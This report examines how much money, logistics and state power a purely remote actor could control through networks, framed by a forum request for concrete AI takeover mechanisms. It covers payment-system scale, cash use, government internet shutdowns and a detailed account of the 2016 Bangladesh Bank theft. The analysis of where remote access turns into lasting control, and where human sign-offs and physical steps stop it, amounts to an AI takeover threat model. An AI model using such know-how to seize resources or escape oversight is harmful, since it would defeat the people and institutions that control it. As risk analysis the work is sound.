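# How much financial, logistical and state power can be reached through networked systems

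## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Banks, shipping lines, customs offices and ministries do much of their daily work by sending instructions between computers. A payment, a container booking or a new entry in a land register often begins as a message that software checks and carries out. The check is the same whether the sender is in the next room or on another continent. Thieves, extortionists and governments have all taken advantage of this. How much lasting power over money, goods and people could someone gain if they could act only by sending messages through networks, and could not travel, carry anything or sign in person?

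Katja Grace gave an early plain statement of the problem in 2014, in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*. Grace was then connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of artificial intelligence. Grace wrote that any story in which an AI takes over the world needs some mechanism by which an "ethereal resident of a computer somewhere" comes to command a lot of physical resources, and asked for suggestions that relied only on technology ordinary scientists would expect within 15 years. One reader complained that without stated assumptions the request would produce scary stories and little analysis. Another pointed out that Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, had allegedly ruined a fifth of them, but that nobody could have used it to steer Iran's nuclear programme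 into building weapons for somebody else. A third disagreed, quoting the novel *Dune*: "He who can destroy a thing, controls a thing."

Both remarks contain some truth. A gang that locks a hospital's computers cannot run the hospital, but it may well get money for unlocking them. How far that kind of leverage goes and how long it lasts are largely factual questions, and events in which no AI took part already provide a fair amount of evidence on them.

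### Access, authority and possession

Some people doubt that an AI without a body could do much harm. One reply, which appears in the forum essay *Memetic Judo #2*, is that a human dictator could not invade another country alone either. This is true, but a dictator's orders work because soldiers and officials treat them as valid. A stranger who got hold of the dictator's telephone could reach the same generals and might get an order or two through, but probably could not start a war.

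It helps to distinguish access, authority and possession, which people mix up in ordinary speech. Access means that a system accepts an order. Authority means that other people treat the order as valid. Possession means that whoever gave the order keeps the result.

A hypothetical bank transfer illustrates all of these terms. A furniture maker in Buffalo, New York, keeps its money at a local bank. One Tuesday morning, a thief who has stolen the finance manager's password and login code tells the bank to send $600,000 to a trading company's account in Ohio. The bank's software finds that the password and code match its records and accepts the order at 9:05, which means the thief has access.

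The bank's staff, two sets of lawyers and perhaps a judge decide whether the order binds the furniture maker. Under New York law it may, even though nobody at the company agreed to the payment. If a bank and its customer have agreed on a security procedure, the rule in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2026) treats an order that passes the procedure as the customer's own, "whether or not authorized". The procedure must be commercially reasonable, and the bank must prove that it followed the procedure and acted in good faith. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203* (2025) includes an exception that depends on how the thief got in. The company generally stays bound, even if it was not at fault, if the thief reached its equipment or got the necessary information from a source it controlled. A correct password can therefore have much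 the same effect as authority, for a while and between certain parties, but the rules only divide up the loss and give the thief no right to the money.

At noon the company's bookkeeper notices the payment and telephones the bank. The company's chance of recovering the $600,000 now depends on whether it is still in Ohio. The New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025) lets a sender cancel an order that a bank has already accepted only if the bank agrees or a rule of the payment system allows cancellation without its agreement. Once the payee's bank has accepted the order, it must also have been unauthorised or a mistake of certain kinds, such as a duplicate. If the cancellation succeeds, the payee's bank may recover the money from the payee as far as the law of mistake and restitution permits, but that right is worth little if the payee has emptied the account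 and disappeared.

A victim's best hope is usually that somebody freezes the receiving account before the thief empties it. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has a team that contacts receiving banks to request freezes. According to IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, the team handled 3,574 incidents of fraudulent transfers to accounts inside the United States in 2025. Victims had sent $833.0 million, and the freezes stopped thieves from spending $507.0 million of it, or 61%, even though the banks had already carried out the transfers. Frozen money has not yet been returned to its owner, and the team acts only on complaints that meet its criteria, so thieves probably do better overall than the 61% suggests.

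Even legitimate authority has limits. One commenter on Grace's request asked whether an AI in charge of a company would control it, or would only have the freedom that others allow a chief executive. A chief executive can negotiate a merger but could not get staff to start mass-producing nerve gas.

### Credentials, settlement, finality and hubs

A credential is the password, key or token by which a system recognises someone as entitled to give it orders. The word is older than computers, and *B.2 Terminology*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a new ambassador who presents a letter from the home government. NIST mostly uses the word more narrowly, for the record that ties a person's identity to the device or secret they log in with, but one definition in its *credential* entry is close to the everyday sense: "evidence attesting to one's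 right to credit or authority". A correct password shows only that the sender knows it, and a good deal of crime depends on the inference that the sender is also, for example, the finance manager. A system is reachable when anyone who holds the right credentials, or has some other form of access, can instruct it from a distance.

Settlement is the moment when money or an asset passes to its new holder and the debt is discharged. It can happen well after the order is placed. Some payment systems add up what the banks owe one another and settle only the differences, at fixed times. Others settle each payment individually and immediately. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from the CPMI, an international committee of central banks, distinguishes a provisional transfer, which one of the parties may still revoke, from final settlement, which is "irrevocable and unconditional"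 and happens at "a legally defined moment".

Finality is the point after which nobody can reverse a settled transfer without the receiver's consent or a court's order. In banking, the law and the rules of each payment system fix that point. On a blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency, it depends mostly on how hard it would be to rewrite the record. Payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's service for transfers between banks, settle one at a time in central bank money and are final as soon as they are processed, according to *Appendix B*, the glossary of an American handbook on wholesale payments. A bank or a court can still freeze the account that received a final payment, so a thief may be unable to move the money even though the payment stands.

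A network consists of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. A hub is an organisation or system through which an unusually large share of a network's traffic passes. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that global economic networks tend to become very unequal. Newcomers connect to nodes that already have many ties. A service is worth more to each user when more people use it, and central nodes gain information and experience that make them still more attractive. An established hub is hard to displace because a rival has to persuade many users to move at the same time. Their examples include Swift, the messaging service banks use to send one another payment instructions; Euroclear, which settles securities trades; and the card networks Visa and Mastercard. They exempt some trade, such as commodities that have many suppliers and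 need no network infrastructure.

A hub is attractive to a distant actor because one point of entry leads to many places. It may also be a single point of failure, CPMI's term for any part whose breakdown brings down the entire system. Farrell and Newman examine what governments can do with hubs by lawful command. A state with jurisdiction over a hub can read what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state also needs domestic institutions that allow it to give such orders. In their account, the United States and its allies could do both in financial messaging, as long as they agreed with one another. The United States could also collect information from internet traffic, but it had no domestic institutions that would let it demand another country's exclusion. The power in these examples is the ability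 to compel the people who run the hub, which is authority in the sense above and does not come with a stolen password.

### Four questions for every case

These distinctions turn into four questions that one can put to any incident:

1. What could someone order remotely?
2. Was the effect disruption, theft or control?
3. How long did the effect last, and how much did the actor retain?
4. At which step did a person or a place decide the outcome?

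Disruption means stopping a system or making it unusable without being able to direct it, which is roughly what the commenter thought Stuxnet had achieved. Control is much stronger and means making a system or institution do what one wants, repeatedly over time. Theft falls between the two, since a thief directs the system once or a few times and then has to get away with the proceeds. Retention means keeping a gain after others have noticed it and tried to undo it, so a gain that nobody has yet challenged is little evidence of retention.

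The last question is about two obstacles, human sign-offs and physical steps. A human sign-off is a step that takes effect only when an authorised person approves it, and a physical step needs a person or a machine in a particular place. Outsiders can get past both, for example by deceiving or bribing the person who signs, or by hiring someone to drive a truck. But a purely remote actor depends on somebody else at these steps, so they are the natural place to look for a limit.

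In the Buffalo example, the thief could order the entire transfer remotely, and the effect was theft. The loss lasted about three hours if the Ohio bank froze the money that day, and indefinitely if it did not. A bookkeeper who happened to look at the account and whoever answered the telephone in Ohio decided the outcome. Real cases are messier, and in several of them the answer to the third question depends on when one stops counting.

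### How the cases were chosen, and what they leave out

The evidence comes from ten cases or groups of cases. Two are thefts, one from Bangladesh's central bank and one from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. One group covers electronic trading, with the American "flash crash" of 2010 and the trading firm Knight Capital, and another covers the ways people undo transactions afterwards. The logistics case is the 2017 attack on the shipping company Maersk. Two cover state power, one through the digital governments of Estonia, India and Ukraine and the other through the access that newcomers gained to the US Treasury's payment systems in 2025. Another group covers attacks on Costa Rica, Ireland's health service and the American firm Change Healthcare with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's data to extract a payment. The last two are the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and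 the sanctions that cut Russian banks off from Swift and froze Russian reserves.

All of these cases are large and have a substantial public record. Together they cover finance, logistics and the state, though finance is overrepresented and only Maersk is strictly a logistics case. Choosing cases this way introduces at least two biases.

Failed or discovered operations leave better records than quiet ones. Farrell (2013), in *What's the real cybersecurity risk*, repeats a remark that one of Stuxnet's architects made to the journalist David Sanger, comparing good cyberattacks to good bank frauds: "They work best when the victim doesn't even know he's been robbed." Oppenheimer (2024), in *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, tried to work out which kinds of attack are missing from the public record. The study measured how long attacks by or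 against the governments of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) took to reach the press. The delay depended on whether the attacker was a state and on whether the attack targeted the secrecy, correctness or availability of information. Oppenheimer argues that attacks which never surface probably resemble those that surface slowly. If so, the missing attacks are least likely to come from non-state actors or to disable systems.

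Nobody can test that assumption directly, and five allied governments are a narrow sample. If it holds even roughly, the record is fairly good for outages and ransomware and poorest for covert state operations, where one would expect to find lasting control if anyone had achieved it. Large thefts of money are probably nearer the well-recorded end, because banks routinely check their records against one another's and tend to notice a missing hundred million dollars. The cases are therefore much better evidence of what is possible than of what is impossible, and the absence of a known example of secret, lasting control is only weak evidence against it.

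The other bias is that the main actors were all human, even where software placed the trades or spread the damage. People can open an account at a counter, meet a buyer or threaten someone in person, but they also sleep, fall out with their accomplices and get arrested. An AI system would lack these advantages and most of these weaknesses, so whether the same limits would apply to it needs a separate argument.

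## How much payment, work and communication runs through networks, and how much does not

Almost all payments by value travel as electronic messages between banks, so the limit on how much money someone could reach through networks is high. The limit is much lower for everyday purchases, work and communication. In 2024, shoppers in the euro area paid cash for slightly more than half of their purchases by number. More than half of the world's workers have informal jobs, and about a quarter of the world's people do not use the internet.

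### Large payments

Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's transfer service, carried more than $4.7 trillion on an average day in mid-2025, according to a Federal Reserve release on Business Wire. CHIPS, the main private system, averaged $2.01 trillion a business day in 2025 and $2.21 trillion in the first four months of 2026, according to *CHIPS Network Volume and Value Statistics* (2026) from its owner, The Clearing House. CHIPS is a good example of a hub. Only 42 institutions take part directly, ten fewer than in 2011, although the number of daily payments has grown by two thirds since then.

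The euro area's equivalent of Fedwire is T2, which the central banks of the euro area run together. According to the ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* (2026), T2 settled 431,067 euro payments worth €1,933 billion on an average day in 2025. (The ECB is the European Central Bank.)

Most payments in Fedwire and T2 are fairly small, and a few very large ones make up most of the value. The average Fedwire payment in 2024 was $5.4 million, but the median was only about $18,000 (Federal Reserve, 2025). In T2 the average was €4.5 million and the median €6,770. Payments that banks made for their customers were 65% of T2's traffic by number but 15% by value, while payments between banks were 27% by number and 55% by value.

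Wages, bills and transfers between people mostly travel by other electronic routes. Among these routes in the United States, the ACH network handles the most payments, which it processes in batches. Nacha's *Same Day ACH and Business-to-Business Payments Propel ACH Network Volume Growth* (2026) reports 35.2 billion ACH payments in 2025. Instant payment systems are newer. The United States has RTP, covered in The Clearing House's *RTP Network Volume and Value Statistics*, and FedNow. The value of payments through FedNow grew more than twentyfold in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *FedNow Service Volume and Value Statistics* (2026). The euro area has TIPS.

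| System | Payments in 2025 | Value in 2025 | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedwire (US, large payments) | about 220 million | about $1,180 trillion | $5.4 million |
| CHIPS (US, large payments) | 158 million | $503 trillion | $3.2 million |
| T2 (euro, large payments) | 110 million | €493 trillion | €4.5 million |
| ACH (US, batches) | 35.2 billion | $93 trillion | $2,600 |
| RTP (US, instant) | 447 million | $1.45 trillion | $3,200 |
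| FedNow (US, instant) | 8.4 million | $0.85 trillion | $101,000 |
| TIPS (euro, instant) | 998 million | €0.79 trillion | €794 |

The Fedwire row is an estimate based on the average payment from 2024 and the daily figure multiplied by 250 business days. The other rows come from the operators' counts, and the T2 and TIPS rows include only euro payments. TIPS handled about nine times as many euro payments as T2 in the year but moved less than 0.2% of the value.

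Large American banks move very little money by cheque. Among the 100 largest American deposit-taking institutions in 2022, wire transfers made up 90% of the combined value of wires, ACH payments and cheques, and cheques made up 1%, according to Federal Reserve data in InsuranceNewsNet's *NEW FED DATA*. A wire is one kind of credit transfer, a payment that the payer tells a bank to send. In 2024, credit transfers made up 86% of the value of cashless payments in advanced economies and 94% in emerging ones, according to data that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, collected from its members and reported in April 2026.

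Many international payments also depend on Swift messages. Swift counted roughly 45 million messages a day in 2022, from more than 11,000 institutions. The message count is a poor measure of the value of payments, because Swift holds no money and many of its messages are confirmations or concern securities. The figures do indicate how many institutions would notice losing the service, and this reliance is why governments have used Swift for sanctions.

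All of this is reachable in the sense defined above, but almost nobody reaches it directly. A company in Ohio that wants to make a Fedwire payment asks its bank to send it, and most of the world's banks, if they need T2, reach it through one of its direct participants. A remote actor therefore has to get a customer's bank to accept an order, or get inside an institution that has its own connection.

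The systems also have set operating hours. Fedwire closes at 7 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and reopens at 9 p.m. on Sunday. In 2024 the Federal Reserve asked whether Fedwire should open every day of the year. Large banks mostly supported the idea, but a large majority of the small and midsize banks that replied opposed it, partly because of staffing costs. The Federal Reserve settled on six days a week, starting in 2028 or 2029. Software could presumably process payments all weekend, but many banks want staff on duty while payments are being processed.

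### Why turnover is not wealth

Numbers this large do not mean that anyone with the right password could reach an enormous sum of money, as a comparison of Fedwire with the American economy shows.

US gross domestic product was about $30 trillion in 2025, according to The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine. Fedwire moves $4.7 trillion every working day, so it settles the equivalent of annual US GDP in a little over six working days. T2 takes about eight days of operation to settle the equivalent of the euro area's annual GDP, according to the ECB.

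GDP counts each finished good or service once, whereas Fedwire turnover counts every transfer, even when the same dollars go back and forth. If one bank lends another $1 billion overnight at an annual rate of 4%, the loan and its repayment add $2 billion to turnover but generate only about $110,000 of interest income. In the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire Funds Service* table, average daily turnover fell from $3.52 trillion in 2014 to $2.77 trillion in 2019, although American output rose every year in that period.

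The stock of money in the accounts is a better measure of what a thief could find. Banks held $2.9 trillion at the Federal Reserve on 5 February 2026, according to *The Payment System Puts a Floor on the Fed's Balance Sheet* (Duffie, 2026). Fedwire transfers a little more than one and a half times that amount each day. The US Treasury's account held another $0.9 trillion.

Even that stock is far more than anyone could expect to take, because banks need it to pay one another. Duffie's paper is mostly about what happens when it runs short. Some large banks hold back their outgoing payments, others expect delays and hold back theirs, and interest rates in the money markets jump, as they did in September 2019, when nothing had been stolen. A thief who diverted a sizeable share of the flow would probably set off the same reaction within hours, causing disruption while most of the money was still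 in the system.

CHIPS further widens the gap between the value of payments and the money needed to settle them, because it settles mostly the differences between what banks owe one another. In panel remarks published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Du said CHIPS needs about $96 billion of funding for roughly $2 trillion of daily payments. CLS, which settles currency trades, reduces $7.9 trillion a day to about $300 billion.

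Individual orders can still be large. Fedwire accepts single transfers of up to one cent less than $10 billion. If an attacker got a transfer that size through, whether they kept the money would depend on the receiving bank, as in the Buffalo example.

### Shops and cash

Shoppers bypass banks much more often, by paying in cash. In the Federal Reserve's yearly diary study, a sample of Americans record what they pay and how. In 2024 cash made up 14% of their payments by number and a smaller share by value, since people use cash mainly for small purchases. The ECB's survey for the same year found that cash made up 52% of payments in euro area shops and similar places by number and 39% by value, down from 59% and 42% in 2022. The share by number ranged from 22% in the Netherlands to 67% in Malta.

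The American figure of 14% includes bills and online purchases, which people almost never pay in cash, while the European figure of 52% covers only payments in person. This explains some of the gap, though Europeans do use more cash.

Newer national figures follow the ECB's trend, though unevenly. Latvia's central bank put cash at 21% of payments in February 2026, a record low, down from 42% in 2017, according to BB.LV's *More and more residents are switching to card and smartphone payments* (2026). The cashless share was only one percentage point higher than a year earlier, having dropped by four points in August 2025 before recovering. In Ireland, the banking federation BPFI (2026) counted 82.2 million cash withdrawals worth €12.2 billion in 2025, about €148 each, while people made over 1.6 billion contactless payments averaging around €19.

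Whether shops accept cash is a separate matter from whether customers use it. An ECB report on businesses, summarised in Crowdfund Insider's *Cash is King*, found that acceptance of mobile payments rose from 36% in 2024 to 68% in 2026. Cash acceptance was still 99% in Greece and Italy, and 76% in Cyprus, the lowest in the euro area. Where most shops take both cash and mobile payments, they can keep selling if one is unavailable for a day. A country whose shops have stopped taking cash depends much more on the network, even if its payment statistics for an average day look similar.

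The large-payment and shop figures differ so much because they weigh payments differently. A single transfer between two banks can be worth more than all the coffee sold in a city in a year. The economy looks almost completely electronic when payments are counted by value, and mixed when they are counted by number. Value is the relevant measure for theft, but the number of payments is a better guide to whether daily life could continue if a network failed or came under somebody's control.

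The stock of cash also remains large. Duffie puts American paper currency at $2.4 trillion in February 2026, not far below what the banks held at the Federal Reserve, and a good deal of it is abroad. In 2024 cash in circulation was as low as 0.9% of GDP in Sweden and 1% in Turkey, according to BIS figures repeated by nocash.ro (2026), compared with around 8% in the United States. A remote actor cannot transfer a banknote over a network, because somebody has to physically pick it up, and whoever holds it afterwards usually has full control of it.

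### People without accounts, formal jobs or the internet

The World Bank's Global Findex survey, which interviews adults in about 140 countries, found in 2024 that 79% of adults had an account with a bank, a similar institution or a mobile-money provider. About 1.3 billion adults had none. Roughly 900 million of them had a mobile phone, so many of them are close to the network even without an account.

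The International Labour Organization estimates that around 58% of the world's workers, about two billion people, are in informal employment. These are jobs that labour law, income tax or social protection does not cover, either on paper or in practice, and they include street trading, casual building work and much of farming. No payroll system lists these workers, so nobody can stop their wages or dismiss them by altering a database. Their employers, if they have one, give instructions face to face or by telephone.

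Informal work can still run through networks. An unlicensed vegetable seller may take payment by phone, and a Nairobi motorcycle taxi driver may find every customer through an app. The ILO figure measures how much work lies outside official records, which limits the administrative reach of a government and therefore of anyone who captures its computers.

*How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimated that 37% of American jobs, accounting for 46% of all wages, could be done entirely from home. It classified occupations by whether they require things such as heavy equipment, outdoor work or direct contact with the public. The share was generally lower in poorer countries. Although the study was about working from home during a pandemic, its figures also give a rough estimate of how much work a person or a program could do through a network alone. They leave out the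 many jobs that are partly remote, and don't account for instructing somebody else to do the physical part.

The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms, estimated that six billion people used the internet in 2025 and 2.2 billion did not. Nearly all of those offline live in low- and middle-income countries. Most are within range of a mobile signal but stay offline because phones or data cost too much, or because they lack the skills or see no reason to use the internet.

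These groups overlap heavily, so adding them together would count many people more than once. A farm labourer in Niger may well be in all of them. People in these groups are hard to instruct or rob from a distance but fairly easy to affect, because even those who never go online buy fuel, medicine and grain that arrived through ports and wholesalers that are online.

### India's attempt to move off cash

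India is a useful test of how fast a government can push an economy onto networks. On the evening of 8 November 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that the 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. They made up 86% of the currency in circulation by value. People could deposit them in banks until the end of the year or, for a while and in small amounts, exchange them for new ones. One aim was to catch people with untaxed money, who would supposedly be afraid to explain it to a bank.

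A single order cancelled most of the country's cash almost instantly because the issuer had the authority to do it, but replacing the notes took months. The printing presses could not keep up, the new notes had to be delivered by lorry, and technicians had to visit some 200,000 cash machines to adjust them because the new notes were a different size. The government and the central bank limited withdrawals, and queues formed outside banks all over the country.

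In 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, reported that ₹15.31 trillion of the ₹15.42 trillion in cancelled notes, or 99.3%, had come back. Holders of untaxed cash had found ways to deposit it, sometimes through other people's accounts. The state had the legal power to make the notes worthless but could not tell whose money was being deposited.

*Cash and the Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) measures the damage from the cash shortage by comparing districts that received new notes early with those that received them much later. It uses employment surveys, banking data and satellite images of lights at night, which capture informal activity that official statistics miss. The paper estimates that the shortage cut output and employment by at least two percentage points in the last quarter of 2016, compared with what would otherwise have happened. The effect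 faded over the next few months. Districts with a worse shortage also took up electronic payments faster.

Using data from a large Indian provider of electronic wallets, Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti found in *Shocks and Technology Adoption* (2023) that wallet use stayed higher in the harder-hit areas after cash returned. They attribute this to wallets becoming more useful as more shops accept them, so that a temporary push can change habits across a whole area. Farrell and Newman describe the same mechanism for hubs.

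The larger change came from the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which the National Payments Corporation of India had launched a few months before the notes were withdrawn. It lets people use a phone to send money instantly between accounts at different banks, usually by scanning a printed code. UPI handled fewer than a million payments in November 2016. In December 2025 it handled 21.6 billion, worth about ₹28 trillion, or an average of around ₹1,300 ($14) each. Several things besides the note withdrawal made this growth possible. Cheap mobile data arrived in the same period, hundreds of millions of people opened bank accounts, many with the help of the Aadhaar identity number, and UPI was free for customers.

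Indians now seem to use phones for many payments they once made in cash while holding about as much cash, relative to income, as they did in 2016. Notes in circulation rose from about ₹18 trillion just before the withdrawal to about ₹37 trillion in March 2025, but the economy also roughly doubled in money terms, so cash was still 11 or 12% of GDP. Some of it is savings, and some is presumably held to avoid tax.

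India has therefore built a very large new payment system that can be reached through networks, while cash remains in use. UPI is also highly centralised. One organisation runs the central switch, and two apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, start more than four fifths of the payments. A failure at any of these would stop many transactions at once, and shops would fall back on cash.

### When governments switch the network off

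A government that controls a territory can also shut down its networks. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Most were local or partial, such as a block on mobile data in one district. Several shutdowns in 2025 and 2026 covered an entire country.

Afghanistan's Taliban government cut internet and mobile phone service nationwide on 29 September 2025 and restored it about two days later. Banks could not work normally, flights stopped, and relatives abroad could not reach their families or send money. United Nations staff went back to radio and a few satellite links. Markets stayed open for people who had cash.

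Uganda's communications regulator ordered operators to suspend public internet access on 13 January 2026, two days before a presidential election. The vote still took place, and when many of the machines for checking voters' fingerprints failed that morning, the electoral commission told its officials to use the paper register. Tanzania had also cut access around its election in October 2025.

Iran went further on 8 January 2026, when the authorities cut the country off from almost all international internet traffic during nationwide protests. Iran has spent years building a domestic network that can carry banking and government services without international connections, and the authorities restored some of those services while foreign sites stayed blocked. Security forces kept receiving orders throughout, and killed large numbers of protesters. Some Iranians stayed in contact through smuggled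 Starlink satellite terminals, which the authorities tried to jam.

In each of these countries, the decisive power was the ability to give orders to telecoms companies with offices, cables and staff on national territory. Almost any functioning government has this authority. A remote actor, however skilled, has no equivalent defence, because it loses its access when the connection is cut.

It is less clear how well shutdowns would work against an intruder. Governments have used them mostly against crowds and voters, whom they could see. To use one against an intruder, they would first have to know the intruder was there, and an intruder working from abroad would lose access only to that country. Shutdowns also do more harm as more services move online. Two days without a network caused serious problems even in Afghanistan, where most people do not use the internet. A government in a country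 where wages, fuel and hospital records all depend on the network would be much slower to shut it down, and the intruder could keep working while officials argued.

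## The Bangladesh Bank theft of 2016

In February 2016, intruders in the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, ordered $951 million of payments from its account in New York. Payments worth $101 million went through, and $81 million reached accounts in Manila. About $66 million of the Manila money was still missing in November 2026. The public record is unusually full because American, Philippine and Bangladeshi authorities investigated the case and a New York court has spent years on the resulting lawsuit.

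### How a central bank pays in dollars

Bangladesh Bank keeps part of the country's foreign reserves in a dollar account it has held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) since 1972. To pay somebody in Manila from that account, it uses correspondent banks, which hold accounts for other banks, often in a foreign currency, and pass payments between them. Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), one of the largest banks in the Philippines, has had such an account with Citibank in New York since 1980.

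If Bangladesh Bank wants to pay $5 million to a shipbuilder that banks with RCBC, it sends a Swift message to the New York Fed. The Fed takes $5 million out of Bangladesh Bank's account and credits Citibank. Citibank adds the money to RCBC's account, and RCBC adds it to the shipbuilder's. The dollars never leave the American banking system. Each bank changes its records because it trusts the instruction it has received.

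Swift authenticates the messages, so the New York Fed can be confident that an order came from Bangladesh Bank's system and was not altered on the way, but it cannot tell who was using that system. Anyone able to send messages from it could therefore order payments out of the reserves. The New York Fed later said that the fraudulent orders had passed the normal authentication.

### A year of preparation

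*Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018) is the main official account of the theft. It is an FBI agent's affidavit supporting charges against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. Shields attributes the theft to a group working for the North Korean government. The affidavit has not been tested at trial because the United States has never arrested Park.

In January and February 2015, members of the group sent Bangladesh Bank employees emails from an invented job applicant, with a link to a CV. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file, and by March the intruders had lasting access to the network. In May somebody opened accounts in Manila in the names of invented people. The intruders reached the bank's Swift system only on 29 January 2016. In one login attempt they used the name of a South American currency exchange, which Shields thinks was a slip by people running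 several break-ins at once.

The thieves sent the orders on Thursday 4 February, starting just before 9 p.m. in Dhaka. According to Bangladesh Bank's lawsuit, as quoted in a preliminary New York ruling (Masley 2023, *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*), they sent 36 orders in about 95 minutes. Most other accounts give 35. It was morning in New York, where staff were at work to process the orders, but the people in Dhaka who could have denied sending them had gone home.

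The timing helped the thieves. Friday and Saturday are the weekend in Bangladesh, Saturday and Sunday are the weekend in New York, and Monday 8 February was the Lunar New Year holiday in the Philippines, so Tuesday was the first day banks in all three places were open. The intruders had also tampered with Bangladesh Bank's records of its outgoing messages, including the printed copies. On the Friday, staff found that the printer was not working. When they got it working again, according to the BBC's *The Lazarus heist*, it printed urgent messages from the New York Fed about the orders. They tried to contact New York, but by then the weekend had started there.

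### From $951 million to $81 million

The New York Fed paid five of the orders and held back thirty, worth $850 million. Its system automatically screens payments for names under American sanctions. According to press reports, the word "Jupiter" triggered it, because the Manila accounts were at RCBC's branch on Jupiter Street and a shipping company with that word in its name was under sanctions over Iran. The match was a coincidence, but it led staff to look at the batch, and they noticed how odd it was for a central bank to pay so much to private individuals. The screening was not reliable, since four of the five orders that got through were for the same branch.

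The fifth payment was $20 million to the Shalika Foundation in Sri Lanka. The thieves had misspelt "Foundation", and an employee at Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment along, asked Bangladesh Bank about it. Staff at the receiving bank had also found the sum suspiciously large for Sri Lanka. Shields credits the receiving bank with catching the payment, while the better-known version credits Deutsche Bank. In both versions a person read the order and doubted it, and Bangladesh Bank got the money back.

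| Stage | Amount | What reduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered from Dhaka | $951 million | |
| Paid by the New York Fed | $101 million | Automated screening, followed by staff review |
| Credited in Manila | $81 million | A clerk's query about a misspelt name |
| Out of the first accounts by 9 February | Nearly $81 million | Almost nothing: a bank holiday delayed the stop requests |
| Still missing in November 2026 | About $66 million | A casino operator returned about $15 million |

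Almost all of the reduction happened in New York, before any money moved. The checks in Manila achieved very little, even though they included the strongest one available, a direct request from the victim to stop payment.

### The money in Manila

RCBC credited the $81 million on Friday 5 February to four of the accounts opened the previous May. In Masley's ruling, Bangladesh Bank alleges that RCBC put a hold on the accounts that evening and that senior managers lifted it about 45 minutes later. It also alleges that somebody signed RCBC out of its Swift server early on Sunday and nobody signed back in until 9:11 on Tuesday morning. Stop requests from Dhaka went unread in the meantime. By 11:37 that morning the accounts were nearly empty, with about $58.2 million withdrawn since the bank reopened. RCBC placed a new hold at 3:31 p.m.

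These are one side's claims, and RCBC denies taking part in the theft. Its lawyers described the opening of the accounts as a lapse in protocols. The Swift terminal may also have been unattended only because it was a holiday weekend, which the thieves could have chosen for that reason.

There is less doubt about what happened to the money at the branch. An investigator told the Philippine court that the branch manager, Maia Deguito, credited the four accounts and that the money ended up in a single dollar account in the name of William Go, a businessman. According to the Philippine Department of Justice, this took "less than two hours". Go denied authorising the account. Bangladesh Bank alleges that a customer relations officer overrode the branch's cash limit to hand over a cardboard box full of banknotes, and that the security cameras were not working from 4 to 9 February.

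A remittance company changed much of the money into pesos between 5 and 13 February. The money then went to casinos, partly through junkets, businesses that bring in wealthy gamblers and handle their money. Philippine law did not yet require casinos to report suspicious transactions to the anti-money-laundering authorities. Chips are also hard to trace, since a player who buys them with stolen cash can leave with what look like winnings.

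All of this needed people in Manila with identity papers, signatures and vehicles, at least one of whom had to work in the right bank. The intruders could not have done it through Bangladesh Bank's Swift terminal, but they did not need to be in Manila themselves. They had found helpers nine months in advance, and the helpers moved faster than the banks did.

The screening in New York makes it hard to say how much these helpers could have handled. If the New York Fed had paid all the orders, the thieves would have had nearly twelve times as much to launder. The helpers could perhaps have moved it between accounts almost as quickly, since software processes large and small transfers in much the same way, but turning it into pesos and gambling chips within a few days would probably have been much harder.

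### What the victims recovered and what the courts decided

The Philippine government recovered about $15 million from a casino operator and returned it to Bangladesh. The Philippine central bank also fined RCBC one billion pesos (about $21 million at the time), which went to the Philippine authorities.

A court in Makati, part of metropolitan Manila, convicted Deguito in January 2019 of eight counts of money laundering. The sentence was four to seven years on each count, as Villanueva reported in *Money laundering decision vs. RCBC exec to help in funds recovery*. The Philippine anti-money-laundering council said that recovering the money was a separate matter. Deguito's appeal failed in 2023, according to ABS-CBN News' *CA upholds Maia Deguito's money laundering conviction over Bangladesh bank heist*.

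Bangladesh Bank sued RCBC and others in a federal court in New York in 2019, and the case later moved to a state court, as The Business Standard's *$81 million heist* explains. RCBC argued that New York was the wrong place for the case because the hack in Bangladesh caused the loss. The judge, Masley, disagreed in 2023, reasoning that the theft began earlier, when RCBC opened the accounts, because the money would otherwise have had nowhere to go. Masley added that the hackers could have picked any bank but "found a favorable environment at RCBC". Masley was deciding whether the case could go ahead, and took Bangladesh Bank's allegations as true for that purpose.

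The case has since narrowed. An appeals court confirmed in 2023 that New York had no jurisdiction over the operator of the Solaire casino, according to GGRAsia. The Daily Star's *NY court allows BB's lawsuit over reserve heist to proceed* reports that in 2024 an appeals court dismissed the claims of conversion (wrongly taking someone else's property) but let the rest continue. Masley (2026), in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, ruled on who had to testify and criticised RCBC's lawyer for raising more than 400 objections during one witness's questioning. The case was still open on 21 April 2026, when Masley issued an order.

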